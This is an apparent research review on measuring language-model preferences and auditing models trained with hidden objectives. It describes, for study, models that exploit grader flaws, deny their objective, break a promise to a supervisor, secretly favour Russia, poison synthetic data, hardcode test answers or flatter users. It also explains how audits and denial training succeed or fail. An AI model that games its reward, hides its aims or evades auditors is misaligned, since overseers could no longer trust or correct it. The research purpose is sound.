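The instruction often produced the wrong costs, and even the costs that best fit the instructed decisions fail to account for about a quarter of them (last column). The uninstructed figures need some care because several models deferred almost every time in some tasks. A very low cost of deferring fits such behaviour well, but we learn little from it about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

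Competition from native preferences is one explanation for the shortfall. A model with a strong habit of deferring may reduce its deferrals only partly when told that deferring carries a high loss. But some of the shortfall probably comes from the prompt's wording. The prompt tells the model to "consider" the loss function, without telling it to minimize the expected loss. The model also defers by answering "No" when asked whether it can make a decision, and it might take this as a question about its confidence rather than a choice with its own loss. The better performance of GPT-5 with high reasoning suggests that some models also didn't calculate the expected losses.

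Some of what looks like a changed preference in Llama may be a changed diagnosis. Its probability estimates differed by about 0.10 when the researchers repeated the plain question, but by 0.22 when they added costs to the prompt. The other models' beliefs about the patient moved less, and their estimated ratios depended less on which set of beliefs the researchers used.

The researchers predicted in two ways how much the instruction would reduce a model's losses. Predictions that assumed the model adopted the instructed costs exactly had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. Predictions based on costs estimated from the model's decisions under the instruction had a correlation of 0.91, though they had an advantage because the costs came from the same decisions whose results they predicted. Even so, a grader who treated the instructed costs as the right answer would mark down an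 elicitation method that accurately described the model's behavior. The learned preference is the better standard here, as it was in the example of Macbeth's preferences about flats.

The preference is also specific to one prompt. When the researchers left out the costs and instead added the model's own earlier probability estimate, the models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The share of decisions that fitted the estimated costs rose to between 85% and 100%. Adding a helpful fact to the prompt may therefore change the preference that the prompt was supposed to hold fixed.

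### Personas that change the questionnaire and not the conduct

Yamin and colleagues' instruction named the trade-off they measured. Many persona prompts instead name a trait and leave the model to work out what that trait implies. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on twelve chat models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

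One persona was agreeable and the other had strong self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals). The researchers wrote each persona in three styles taken from earlier work. They then gave the models standard personality questionnaires and one behavioral test for each persona.

For the agreeable persona, the conduct test measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as sycophancy. For the self-regulated persona, the test was the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier. Agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic, and self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks.

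The analysis used logistic regression to predict from the scores whether the prompt had included the persona. With a coefficient of β, a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was included by e^β. The table gives the range of β across the three prompt styles.

| Persona | Measure | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness on the questionnaire | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
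| Agreeable | Sycophancy in the dilemmas | -0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation on the questionnaire | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking in the card game | -0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

So the personas showed in the questionnaire answers but hardly in the conduct. The two kinds of coefficient are not strictly comparable, because the questionnaire analysis used six trait scores at once and the conduct analysis used only one, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. For risk-taking, none of the three styles had an effect distinguishable from chance.

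Han and colleagues conclude both that persona prompts change how models describe themselves and that these prompts do not give models matching dispositions.

 

One explanation is that the models failed to act on the instruction, and the other is that stating a trait in the prompt doesn't produce the conduct that goes with it in people. The evidence supports the second explanation much better. Nobody told the agreeable persona to give up its moral opinions, and a person can be warm and cooperative while keeping them. A player with excellent self-control might turn over more cards than a timid one if the odds favour it. When an instruction names the conduct directly, as in Gilg and colleagues' line about adoring cheese, models' choices do shift.

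The questionnaires were also an imperfect record of what the prompt contained. The self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness (β of 4.2 to 4.8) even more than self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness. Someone trying to identify the implanted trait from these scores would probably have named conscientiousness, which is close to self-regulation but not the same trait.

The models' questionnaire scores also predicted their behavior poorly when the models had no special persona. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the human direction. The gap between scores and behavior may therefore be narrower in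 stronger models, and the study included no reasoning models.

### The answer stays in view

A bad questionnaire can easily get a perfect score when the prompt contains the target, because the model can simply repeat it. Suppose the prompt states that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, but the model's decisions imply a ratio of two. If the model answers "four", the questionnaire scores perfectly against the target even though the answer misdescribes how the model decides.

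Cases like this are also the most useful for a test, because they separate copying from accurate description. A questionnaire result of 4 repeats the prompt, while a result of 2 reflects something about how the model decides. Yamin and colleagues' method could supply many such cases, since it measures where each instruction failed. The researcher would have to score the answers against the ratio estimated from the model's decisions, which has errors of its own.

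Another option is to make the target preferences harder to copy by giving the persona a biography that doesn't state them. The biography of a marathon-running surgeon doesn't list the articles she would like, so a method has to get at those preferences some other way. But the researcher can't read them from the biography either, and the right answer becomes less certain as the prompt leaves more to inference.

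Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of personas often weakened over long interactions, so an interview that lasts many turns might begin with one set of preferences and end with another. The household agent largely avoids this because its program supplies the weights again each time the agent plans or revises a plan. However, this repetition also keeps the answer in the prompt, where the agent can read it. Prompted preferences can also leak into replies on unrelated subjects, which a later section discusses.

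### Keeping the preferences in a program

A researcher can avoid both fading and competition from native preferences by not asking the model to hold the preferences. Zhang, Chao and colleagues built simulated users this way in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026). Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, tests whether AI agents can work out what a user wants when the user explains it badly, changes their mind and runs out of patience.

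A program stores each user's intent as a type of task and a set of conditions, such as the features and maximum price of a product in an online shop. It also controls what the user discloses, how the user responds to a proposal and when the user's wishes change. The language model only identifies which of the stored conditions a question is about and puts the information the program selects into words.

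Suppose the simulated user wants a blue, waterproof jacket for under £80, but the opening request leaves out "waterproof". If the agent asks what weather the jacket is for, the language model matches the question to the missing condition, the program releases that condition, and the language model writes something like "It rains a lot here". If the agent proposes a cotton jacket, the program can check it against the stored conditions. Neither the reply nor the check depends on the language model's own taste in jackets.

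The researchers checked in three ways that each faulty request had the fault they intended. Two language models independently compared the request with the true intent and had to identify the same change, such as a missing condition or a wrong value. A mechanical check then confirmed, for example, that a value the user was supposed to withhold did not appear in the text. Finally, the researchers ran both the true intent and the request as written through the original task. A missing condition should change the result, for example by letting in more products, while an oddly phrased but complete request should give the same result.

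Each user also has a budget of patience. A question uses some of it and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user's intent can change as patience runs down or when a question makes the user reconsider. For example, a question about colour might lead the user to prefer green. The user doesn't fully announce the change, so the agent has to discover it.

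This design still uses personas, but they affect only the user's manner. The five personas are based on a psychological classification of decision styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. They change how much the user discloses, how patient the user is and how readily the user reconsiders. Separating manner from preferences is useful because in Li and colleagues' experiment, one persona prompt determined both what the simulated person preferred and how that person talked, so either could have caused a failed interview.

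The stored preferences are exact at every moment, including just after a change, which is not true of any of the trained or prompted models. The answers the interviewer receives are less exact, because the language model may match a question to the wrong condition or word an answer misleadingly. An elicitation method would then get a false answer that isn't due to a flaw in the method. Comparing the program's decisions with the finished text would catch many of these errors.

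This arrangement suits methods that learn preferences from conversation or observed choices. It can show whether an interviewer asks useful questions, whether an estimator recovers the right trade-offs from noisy answers, and how quickly either detects a change in preferences. Yamin and colleagues' cost estimates would be easy to check the same way, by giving the estimator decisions from a program with known costs.

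A simulated user whose preferences are stored in a program can't be used to test a method that reads internal activity, such as Gilg and colleagues' probe. The preference for a waterproof jacket is in the program, and the network processes it only when it has to mention rain. Such a user also can't show how a method copes with a model that has preferences of its own, because the design prevents those preferences from affecting any decision. A method could recover the stored conditions perfectly and still fail on a model that is told to treat deferral as a serious drawback but keeps deferring.

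## Training a hidden objective and the denial of it

A model with a hidden objective has its goal only in its weights, so it can't copy the goal from a system prompt. It has also learned to deny having one, so a method that finds the goal must use something other than the model's description of itself.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built an influential example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model tries to get high scores from the system that grades AI answers, even when this makes its answers worse for users. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the model and its training data.

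### Documents about flawed graders

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in the reward model, for example by flattering users if the reward model scores flattery too highly.

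Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws. Reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate, answers that recommend films, and numbers with needless decimal places, and mark down medical answers that send the user to a doctor. An ordinary model is unlikely to act as if these claims were true. The flaws therefore serve much the same purpose as Macbeth's random weights, which common sense could not predict.

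Training began with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict documents describing all 52 flaws and a fictitious Oxford study that had discovered them. This stage did not reward the model for exploiting the flaws.

The next stage trained the model to exploit the flaws during conversations. Marks and colleagues used SFT on answers written under a special system prompt, followed by reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own high-scoring answers. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used only DPO. The document-trained Llama wrote six answers to each request, four of them under instructions to maximize the reward model's score. A judge model then listed the flaws each answer could have exploited and those it did exploit, and the answer earned a point for every flaw on both lists. A chocolate recipe followed by a film recommendation would earn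 two points. The two best answers became the chosen ones for DPO, and the two worst became the rejected ones.

The researchers trained on 46 of the 52 flaws at this stage. They held out five others by removing every example in which the judge thought one of the five had come up or could have. The remaining flaw is presumably the supposed tendency of reward models to give very low scores to answers that blame an AI's behaviour on flaws in its training.

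The last stage trained the model to deny its objective. Another AI model questioned it in many ways, and DPO favoured answers that hid the objective over those that revealed it. Within the fiction, denial is another way to earn a high score. Before this stage, automated questioning easily got the model to talk about reward models and their flaws. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective. The model still exploited the flaws about as often as before.

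### Flaws the model had only read about

Marks and colleagues found that their model exploited flaws it had read about but never practised on. This is what we would expect if training had given it a general aim of scoring well, which should lead it to exploit any flaw it knows about. A model that had learned just 46 habits should leave the five held-out flaws alone.

The replication repeated this check with five trained flaws and all five held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 requests for each flaw, so each version of the model gave 1,000 answers. DPO made the model exploit both groups of flaws more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

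Five flaws are a small sample, no matter how many requests are used to test each one. The requests also made the opportunity obvious, for instance by asking for a recipe in which chocolate would be plainly wrong. The check therefore shows that the tendency extends beyond the training examples, but it provides little evidence about subtler opportunities.

The result also depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with SFT on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained flaws more often, but it exploited the held-out flaws less often than it had after training on the documents. They suggest that the filter for held-out flaws may have leaked. Suppose one held-out flaw was adding chocolate to recipes. The judge would easily spot a recipe with chocolate and remove it, but it might miss a recipe without chocolate. The recipes left in the data would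 then contain no chocolate, and SFT would teach the model to write more like them. DPO learns only from the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. If neither recipe contains chocolate, the difference lies in other flaws, so DPO would still teach the model to exploit flaws in general.

The two models were trained on the same documents and largely the same answers, but the SFT model learned something close to a list of habits, while the DPO model learned something more general. They would have seemed to differ only in degree if they had been tested only on the trained flaws.

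### Pursuing the score or playing the part

The documents also gave the model a reason to exploit the held-out flaws that doesn't involve wanting a high score. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reprints what appears to be the background story for these documents. In the story, reward models have odd preferences, and the AI models trained on them behave accordingly, so much so that a television host makes fun of their chocolate recipes. A model trained on many such documents might put chocolate in a salad dressing because the AI models in them behave that way.

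Some of the replication's results fit this reading. The document-trained Llama exploited the held-out flaws before anyone had trained it to exploit anything, and often enough that SFT reduced the rate. When questioned before the denial stage, one version wrote that its odd way of writing probabilities was common among AI language models and mentioned the Oxford study, which reads like a repetition of an article.

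But this reading doesn't easily explain the readiness to confess either. In the background story, AI models that are asked about these behaviours never mention reward models. A model playing that role faithfully should have denied everything without any denial training, and so should a model that cared about its score, since the supposed penalty for such admissions is severe. The Llama in the example even explained that reward models penalize this kind of admission while it was making one. It seems to have learned facts about graders and a tendency to exploit them without combining the two into a consistent policy.

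A better way to tell the readings apart is to use the prompt to teach the model a flaw that the documents never mentioned. Sheshadri and colleagues put several news articles in the prompt, one of which revealed that reward models favor a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. Other versions of the prompt attributed the preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that has the general aim of raising its score should use more bullet points when the preference is a reward model's. Over training, the difference between the versions grew only slightly for Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, but by 11 percentage points for a corresponding model built on Anthropic's Haiku. By this measure, the Llama version has at most a weak general aim, even though it passed the test on held-out flaws.

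The model's internal activity gives some evidence that its behaviours partly share a mechanism, rather than being a list of unrelated habits. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found one feature that was active both on the training documents and when the model quoted country populations, added decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote. But we would expect some shared mechanism whether the model pursues the score or only plays the part of a model that does, because in both cases the behaviour draws on what it learned from the documents. In the original Llama, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is not very clear.

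Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have a more demanding test of whether a model follows its grader. They train two copies of the model on documents with opposite content. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. In the other set, the two tastes are swapped. The result is the grader gap,

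gap = c₁ - c₂

where c₁ is how often the model uses comprehensions when it believes the grader likes them, and c₂ is how often it uses them when it believes the grader likes for-loops. If these rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

Training on one set of documents would reveal much less, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Reading about comprehensions may simply bring them to mind, or lead the model to think that users want them too. The first effect should raise both rates by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. Naming an authority with the opposite taste makes it harder for the model to assume that everyone agrees.

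To validate the test on models whose aims they already knew, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, one of the four sets of coding tasks they used, every version sided with the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

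The test can also detect grader-following that nobody implanted. Højmark and colleagues applied it to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

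This test would give a clearer answer than five held-out flaws can if it were applied to the model that exploits reward-model flaws. If the new documents described only what the grader rewards, and not how AI models behave, the model would have no described behaviour to imitate. It could still pass by acting out the general idea that AI models please their graders. It would then do whatever it believed a grader rewards, which for predicting its choices is much the same as having the aim. A later section discusses whether it would also value the score.

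### From one audited model to fifty-six

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could find the objective without knowing what it was. Four teams investigated the model with various auditing tools, and three found it. A team that knows the answer can't repeat the test, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the test to an AI investigator instead, which also found the objective.

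Testing an auditing method on only one model gives limited evidence, since the method may suit that model's particular training. AuditBench addresses this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of denial training. They also released versions based on Qwen3-14B.

One way of implanting a behaviour was to train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about tests in which researchers had observed that behaviour. The other used 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat to keep the model's other behaviour normal. For the denial training, an automated questioner collected confessions from a model playing the same role, and another model rewrote them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. Half of the AuditBench models then learned by SFT to reproduce the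 rewritten answers. The other half learned by Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which pushed them toward the rewritten answers and away from the confessions. KTO uses separate good and bad examples, whereas DPO needs matched pairs.

The denial stage also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues added so that the models would keep the behaviour while learning to hide it. The document-trained models had therefore seen some demonstrations by the end, so comparing them with the demonstration-trained models doesn't fully separate the effects of the two methods.

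The models learned all the behaviours as part of playing PRISM-4, a fictitious AI from a fictitious company. During testing, the system prompt gave the model this name but did not mention the behaviour. Eliciting preferences without the name may test a different character, as would asking about flats without mentioning Macbeth.

### Which behaviours took hold

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios written to bring out its behaviour. A classifier rated each response on a ten-point scale for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and the researchers counted scores of 5 or more. Every trained Llama model showed its behaviour more than the untrained Llama did, including after denial training.

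The scenarios covered only situations in which the behaviour should appear. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that a high rate in such situations is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may have learned to behave that way everywhere. They recommend removing the trigger and measuring again. For example, one AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company. A model that praised everybody would do just as well in the 50 scenarios without favouring those researchers. The ordinary conversations in the training data should discourage this, but the 50 scenarios could not rule it out.

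Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter standard for 13 of the Qwen versions, which had learned from demonstrations and then received KTO denial training. The standard, fixed in advance, required a model to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts. It also required the lower end of the 95% interval for the model's increase over ordinary Qwen to be above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed.

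The table lists their results and divides the behaviours into preferences, where the model favours some outcome or party, and habits, where it responds in a particular way.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Closer to | Passed on Qwen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to AI regulation | Doubts specific AI laws | Preference | Yes |
| Animal welfare | Withholds help that could harm animals | Preference | Yes |
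| Emotional bond | Steers users toward attachment to it | Preference | Yes |
| Defence of objects | Stands up for the dignity of lifeless things | Preference | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests | Preference | No |
| Self-promotion | Slants summaries in its own favour | Preference | No |
| Data poisoning | Slips AI-welfare messages into synthetic data | Preference | No |
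| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | Habit | Yes |
| Invented citations | Makes up sources on AI safety | Habit | Yes |
| Hardcoded tests | Passes off fixed answers as working code | Habit | Yes |
| Deference | Agrees with users who are wrong | Habit | No |
| Flattery | Compliments the user | Habit | No |
| Reward loopholes | Writes reward functions that an AI could cheat | Habit | No |
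| Growing pep | Gets more excitable as a conversation goes on | Habit | Not tested |

Deciding which of these behaviours reflect preferences is a matter of judgment. Special praise for Anthropic researchers could be favouritism or a reflex triggered by the company's name. Slanted summaries need not mean that the model wants to look good. The distinction still matters when testing a preference questionnaire, because a model that makes up citations may have no preference about them, so it is unclear what it should answer.

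The secret loyalty failed on Qwen, so an elicitation method that found no loyalty to Russia in that model could be right. The failure may partly reflect the classifier's limits, since a subtle bias is hard to detect in any single answer. The loyalty otherwise looks ideal as ground truth, because it concerns real outcomes and ordinary models are unlikely to share it. Llama is larger and may have learned it better, but a researcher should measure the loyalty in Llama again before using it to mark a method wrong.

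### How the training route changes the audit

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave them to an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a classifier matched any guess to the actual behaviour. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

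With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Some behaviours were easy to find this way even though the models rarely confessed. The investigator identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, because a model's refusal to help with a hunting trip reveals its attitude. Opposition to AI regulation was much harder to find. On one document-trained model, conversation alone found it in 1 of 16 audits, while a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by pointing the investigator toward AI policy.

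Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for document-trained models with SFT denial training and 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with KTO denial training. In the most successful tool overall, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text outside any conversation. This tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with SFT denial training and in 82.6% of audits of document-trained models with KTO. On demonstration-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of twelve did worse.

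The format of the training data probably explains this contrast. A model trained on 40,000 articles about PRISM-4's odd behaviour is likely to write something similar when given the opening of an article. An audit that prompts the model this way recovers a description that researchers trained into it, which is different from measuring a preference. A method that succeeds only on document-trained models may therefore be of little use for detecting a preference that nobody wrote down.

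Some of the difference between SFT and KTO may be because the tools suit the kind of model they were tuned on. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 models, all with SFT denial training, including the document-trained model that opposes AI regulation.

Low audit scores also don't mean that a preference questionnaire would fail. The investigator had to come up with the right hypothesis from an open-ended range of possibilities, and it sometimes missed the conclusion even when it had good evidence. A questionnaire that asks about Russia or AI regulation already supplies the hypothesis. The investigator could also be marked wrong for reporting a real tendency that Llama already had, since the researchers did not remove its native quirks.

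### What denial training adds and costs

Denial training deliberately makes a model's reported preference differ from its learned preference. This helps test elicitation methods, because if a model opposes AI regulation in practice but denies it when asked, a method that only repeats the model's self-description will give a clearly wrong answer.

After denial training, a model has a reluctance to talk about the preference as well as the preference itself, and an elicitation method may fail because of the reluctance alone. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tried two indirect methods, having the model write the user's next message and having it continue a third-person description of an assistant. Both revealed the objective before denial training and almost always failed afterwards. The model still exploited the reward-model flaws at about the same rate, so the failures show how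 thorough the denial training was rather than how firmly the objective had taken hold. In Marks and colleagues' original model, the same two methods still revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. The same method can therefore produce different results on two builds of what is meant to be the same model.

A model may also fail to confess because it can't identify its hidden objective. Before denial training, all the document-trained models in AuditBench often confessed, but most of the demonstration-trained ones did not do so reliably. The demonstration-trained models may resemble Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen model at step 1,000, which made choices according to its implanted weights but could barely report them. Anyone who tested the models only after denial training could easily mistake this inability for concealment.

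Testing the method at each stage of training helps separate these explanations. If a questionnaire identifies the objective in 80% of attempts before denial training and 10% afterwards, it can detect the objective but cannot overcome the denial. If it scores 10% both times, denial training did not cause the low score. The replication includes separate adapter weights for each stage, so researchers can make this comparison without training anything.

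Researchers would also need a model that conceals something but lacks the implanted preference, to check that the method isn't just detecting concealment. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) come close to this. One hides a secret word, another hides an instruction, and a third hides what it knows about the user's gender. If a method reported a hidden goal in these models too, its success on a denial-trained model would be much weaker evidence that it detects the implanted preference.

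This is a danger for methods that read internal activity. A forum analysis, *When are concealment features learned*, compared 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers from the replication's training data and found 43 internal features that were consistently more active during concealment. One was absent in the original Llama, so training had apparently created it. The analysis has had no formal review, and some of the features seem to track polite deflection or stock phrases about being an AI. But a probe fitted to distinguish this model from an ordinary one could rely on these features without detecting the objective.

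Pushing a model toward honesty can produce false confessions. One AuditBench tool was meant to make the model more honest by adding a vector to its activations, but the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Confessions, like denials, are therefore not reliable evidence about hidden preferences.

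The model still seems to know what it was trained to deny. *Split Personality Training* (2026) added a separately trained "honest persona" that takes over after the model has answered and reviews the answer. On a Llama 3.3 70B version of Marks and colleagues' model, the persona detected when the model was exploiting a flaw with 96% accuracy and named the flaw involved. But it may have done this by recognizing the chocolate in a recipe and remembering the documents. That would show that the model still knows the list of supposed flaws, but not that it pursues a high score.

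Kane and colleagues test for a hidden behaviour without asking the model about itself. They fine-tune a small part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how readily it picks the behaviour up. They reason that a model with a hidden tendency needs less training. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when they trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. The examples only had to be related to the implanted behaviour. For the model trained to oppose AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing safety reviews inside AI companies.

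Ordinary Qwen lacks both the hidden behaviour and the denial training, so comparing the AuditBench models with it cannot separate the effects of the two. The AuditBench models might learn any odd behaviour faster just because of their earlier training. In a separate experiment on five models of their own, Kane and colleagues trained every model on examples of all five hidden behaviours, and four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the others'. Repeating that design with the seven AuditBench models would show whether the model trained to oppose AI regulation learns to dismiss safety reviews more readily than the model trained to defend animals does, when both have had the same denial training.

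## One preference implanted by seven training methods

AuditBench's document-trained models were easier to audit than its demonstration-trained ones, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not adjust the two groups to show their behaviours equally often, and more frequent behaviours are easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) implanted the same preference in a small model by seven training methods, tuned the training so that every version showed it about equally often, and then tried to detect it from each version's internal activity.

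The preference is for Italian food. When a user asks what to cook for dinner, the model should sometimes suggest risotto instead of the dish it would otherwise have suggested. For contrast, the researchers also gave models eight false beliefs about baking cakes (for example, that the oven should be at 450°F instead of 350°F) and a fixation on submarines, which makes the model bring them up in military discussions. Most of the work used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters whose developers have published its training data. The researchers repeated much of it on Google's Gemma 3 1B.

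### The seven methods

OLMo's original training included a DPO stage with 378,301 pairs of answers. For one version, the researchers took the copy of OLMo from before this stage and reran the stage with modified data. When a pair was about food, another language model rewrote the chosen answer to favour Italian food and left the rejected answer unchanged. This changed about 1.2% of the pairs, or roughly 4,500. The researchers call the method integrated DPO because the model learns the preference during its ordinary training, not in a separate step.

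The other six versions start from OLMo after its DPO stage and add a short round of fine-tuning on one of three kinds of data:

- DPO pairs in which the two answers have the same content, except that the chosen one mentions Italian food
- demonstrations, which are the chosen answers from those pairs without the rejected ones
- documents, such as news articles, advertisements and résumés, that convey the preference indirectly

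The researchers used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Fine-tuning on a single subject tends to leave obvious traces of that subject in a model's activations, and Minder and colleagues had found that adding unrelated data reliably weakened these traces.

### How closely the versions match

The researchers compared the versions by their expression rate, the share of answers that show the preference, on 435 food questions kept out of training. A judge model counted an answer if it made Italian food its main recommendation or rated it above the alternatives. A passing mention of pasta did not count. The researchers made the rates similar across versions by varying the amount of training data and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They also asked each version 1,000 questions on other subjects to see whether Italian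 food came up where it shouldn't.

| OLMo version | Training examples seen | Favours Italian food on food questions | On other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before implanting | none | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 378,301 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| DPO pairs, mixed | 256 | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| DPO pairs, unmixed | 2,560 | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 3,904 | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 1,632 | 11.3% | 0.2% |
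| Documents, mixed | 1,152 | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| Documents, unmixed | 224 | 11.5% | 0.5% |

Every version in the main comparison came within 6 percentage points of its integrated counterpart, except for the two OLMo models that learned the baking beliefs from documents. Those showed the beliefs in 24.4% and 23.4% of answers, against 30.6% for integrated DPO. Some extra runs matched less well. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order left one version 9.5 points short of integrated DPO.

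Six points is a wide margin for the Italian preference, since OLMo favoured Italian food in 3.0% of answers before training. Training raised that rate by 6.2 points in the version with mixed demonstrations and by 11.5 points, nearly twice as much, in the version with unmixed DPO pairs. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, because each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The judge is also less reliable on Italian food, where it matched the labels on 88.6% of examples, compared with about 99% for the baking beliefs and the submarines.

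The five submarine versions in the main comparison are much better matched. They mention submarines in 74.9% to 80.5% of their military answers, up from 20.7% for OLMo before implanting. The researchers left out the two versions trained on documents about submarines because an investigator model could too often guess the fixation from their answers to unrelated questions.

The methods needed very different training to reach equal rates. The version with mixed DPO pairs was trained on 256 examples, while the unmixed one was trained on ten times as many at a tenth of the learning rate. Any difference between them might therefore come from the learning rate rather than the unrelated data. This is hard to avoid, because two methods with the same number of examples and the same learning rate would usually produce different rates.

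### Leakage from training and from prompts

Szablewski and colleagues call it "leakage" when a model shows the implanted behaviour in answers to unrelated questions. Leakage averaged 0.14% across the trained versions in the main comparison and never exceeded 1.0%. The models without implanted behaviour scored 0.02%, probably because of occasional mistakes by the judge or stray questions on the wrong subject.

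Models that were prompted rather than trained to show a behaviour leaked it into unrelated answers far more often. For each behaviour, the researchers tried several wordings of the instructions and kept the one that reached the target rate with the least leakage. The prompted models still showed the behaviour in 1.5% to 12.5% of unrelated answers. The Italian food preference appeared in 2.3% of OLMo's unrelated answers and 6.4% of Gemma's, compared with 9.7% and 16.1% of their answers to food questions.

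Most of Gemma's instruction is about when not to mention Italian food. It excludes stories, code, business advice and any answer where food comes up only in passing. A model this small may be unable to apply so many exceptions, and the exceptions themselves keep Italian food in its context. A larger model might follow the instruction better. But a researcher who uses a prompted preference as ground truth should first measure how often it leaks into answers where it doesn't belong. If a model puts lasagne in bedtime stories, its love of Italian food is easy to detect, so detecting it is only weak evidence that an elicitation method works.

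### Reading the preference from inside

The researchers tried four methods of reading each behaviour from a model's internal activity. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. While the model writes about unrelated subjects, activation steering amplifies the average change that training made to its activations, so what the model learned may show up in exaggerated form. The logit lens converts activations from inside the network into the tokens they would favour if the network stopped there. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change between layers.

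In the main comparison, all four methods used the difference in activations between a version and an earlier copy of the model. For the oracle and steering, an investigator model had to guess the behaviour from the output without being told what it was. The test was easier for the two lenses, because a judge was told the behaviour and only had to pick out the relevant tokens.

The table gives logit-lens scores for OLMo, which are the total probability on relevant tokens, averaged over positions in ordinary conversations.

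| Version | Italian food, middle layer | Italian food, second-to-last layer | Submarines, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 2.4% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| DPO pairs, mixed | 1.4% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO pairs, unmixed | 0.88% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.10% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.09% | 0.01% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 0.12% | 0% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | left out |

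The submarine scores differ by a factor of 20 between versions that mention submarines about equally often. The strength of the behaviour can't explain this, because integrated DPO has the lowest score and the highest expression rate.

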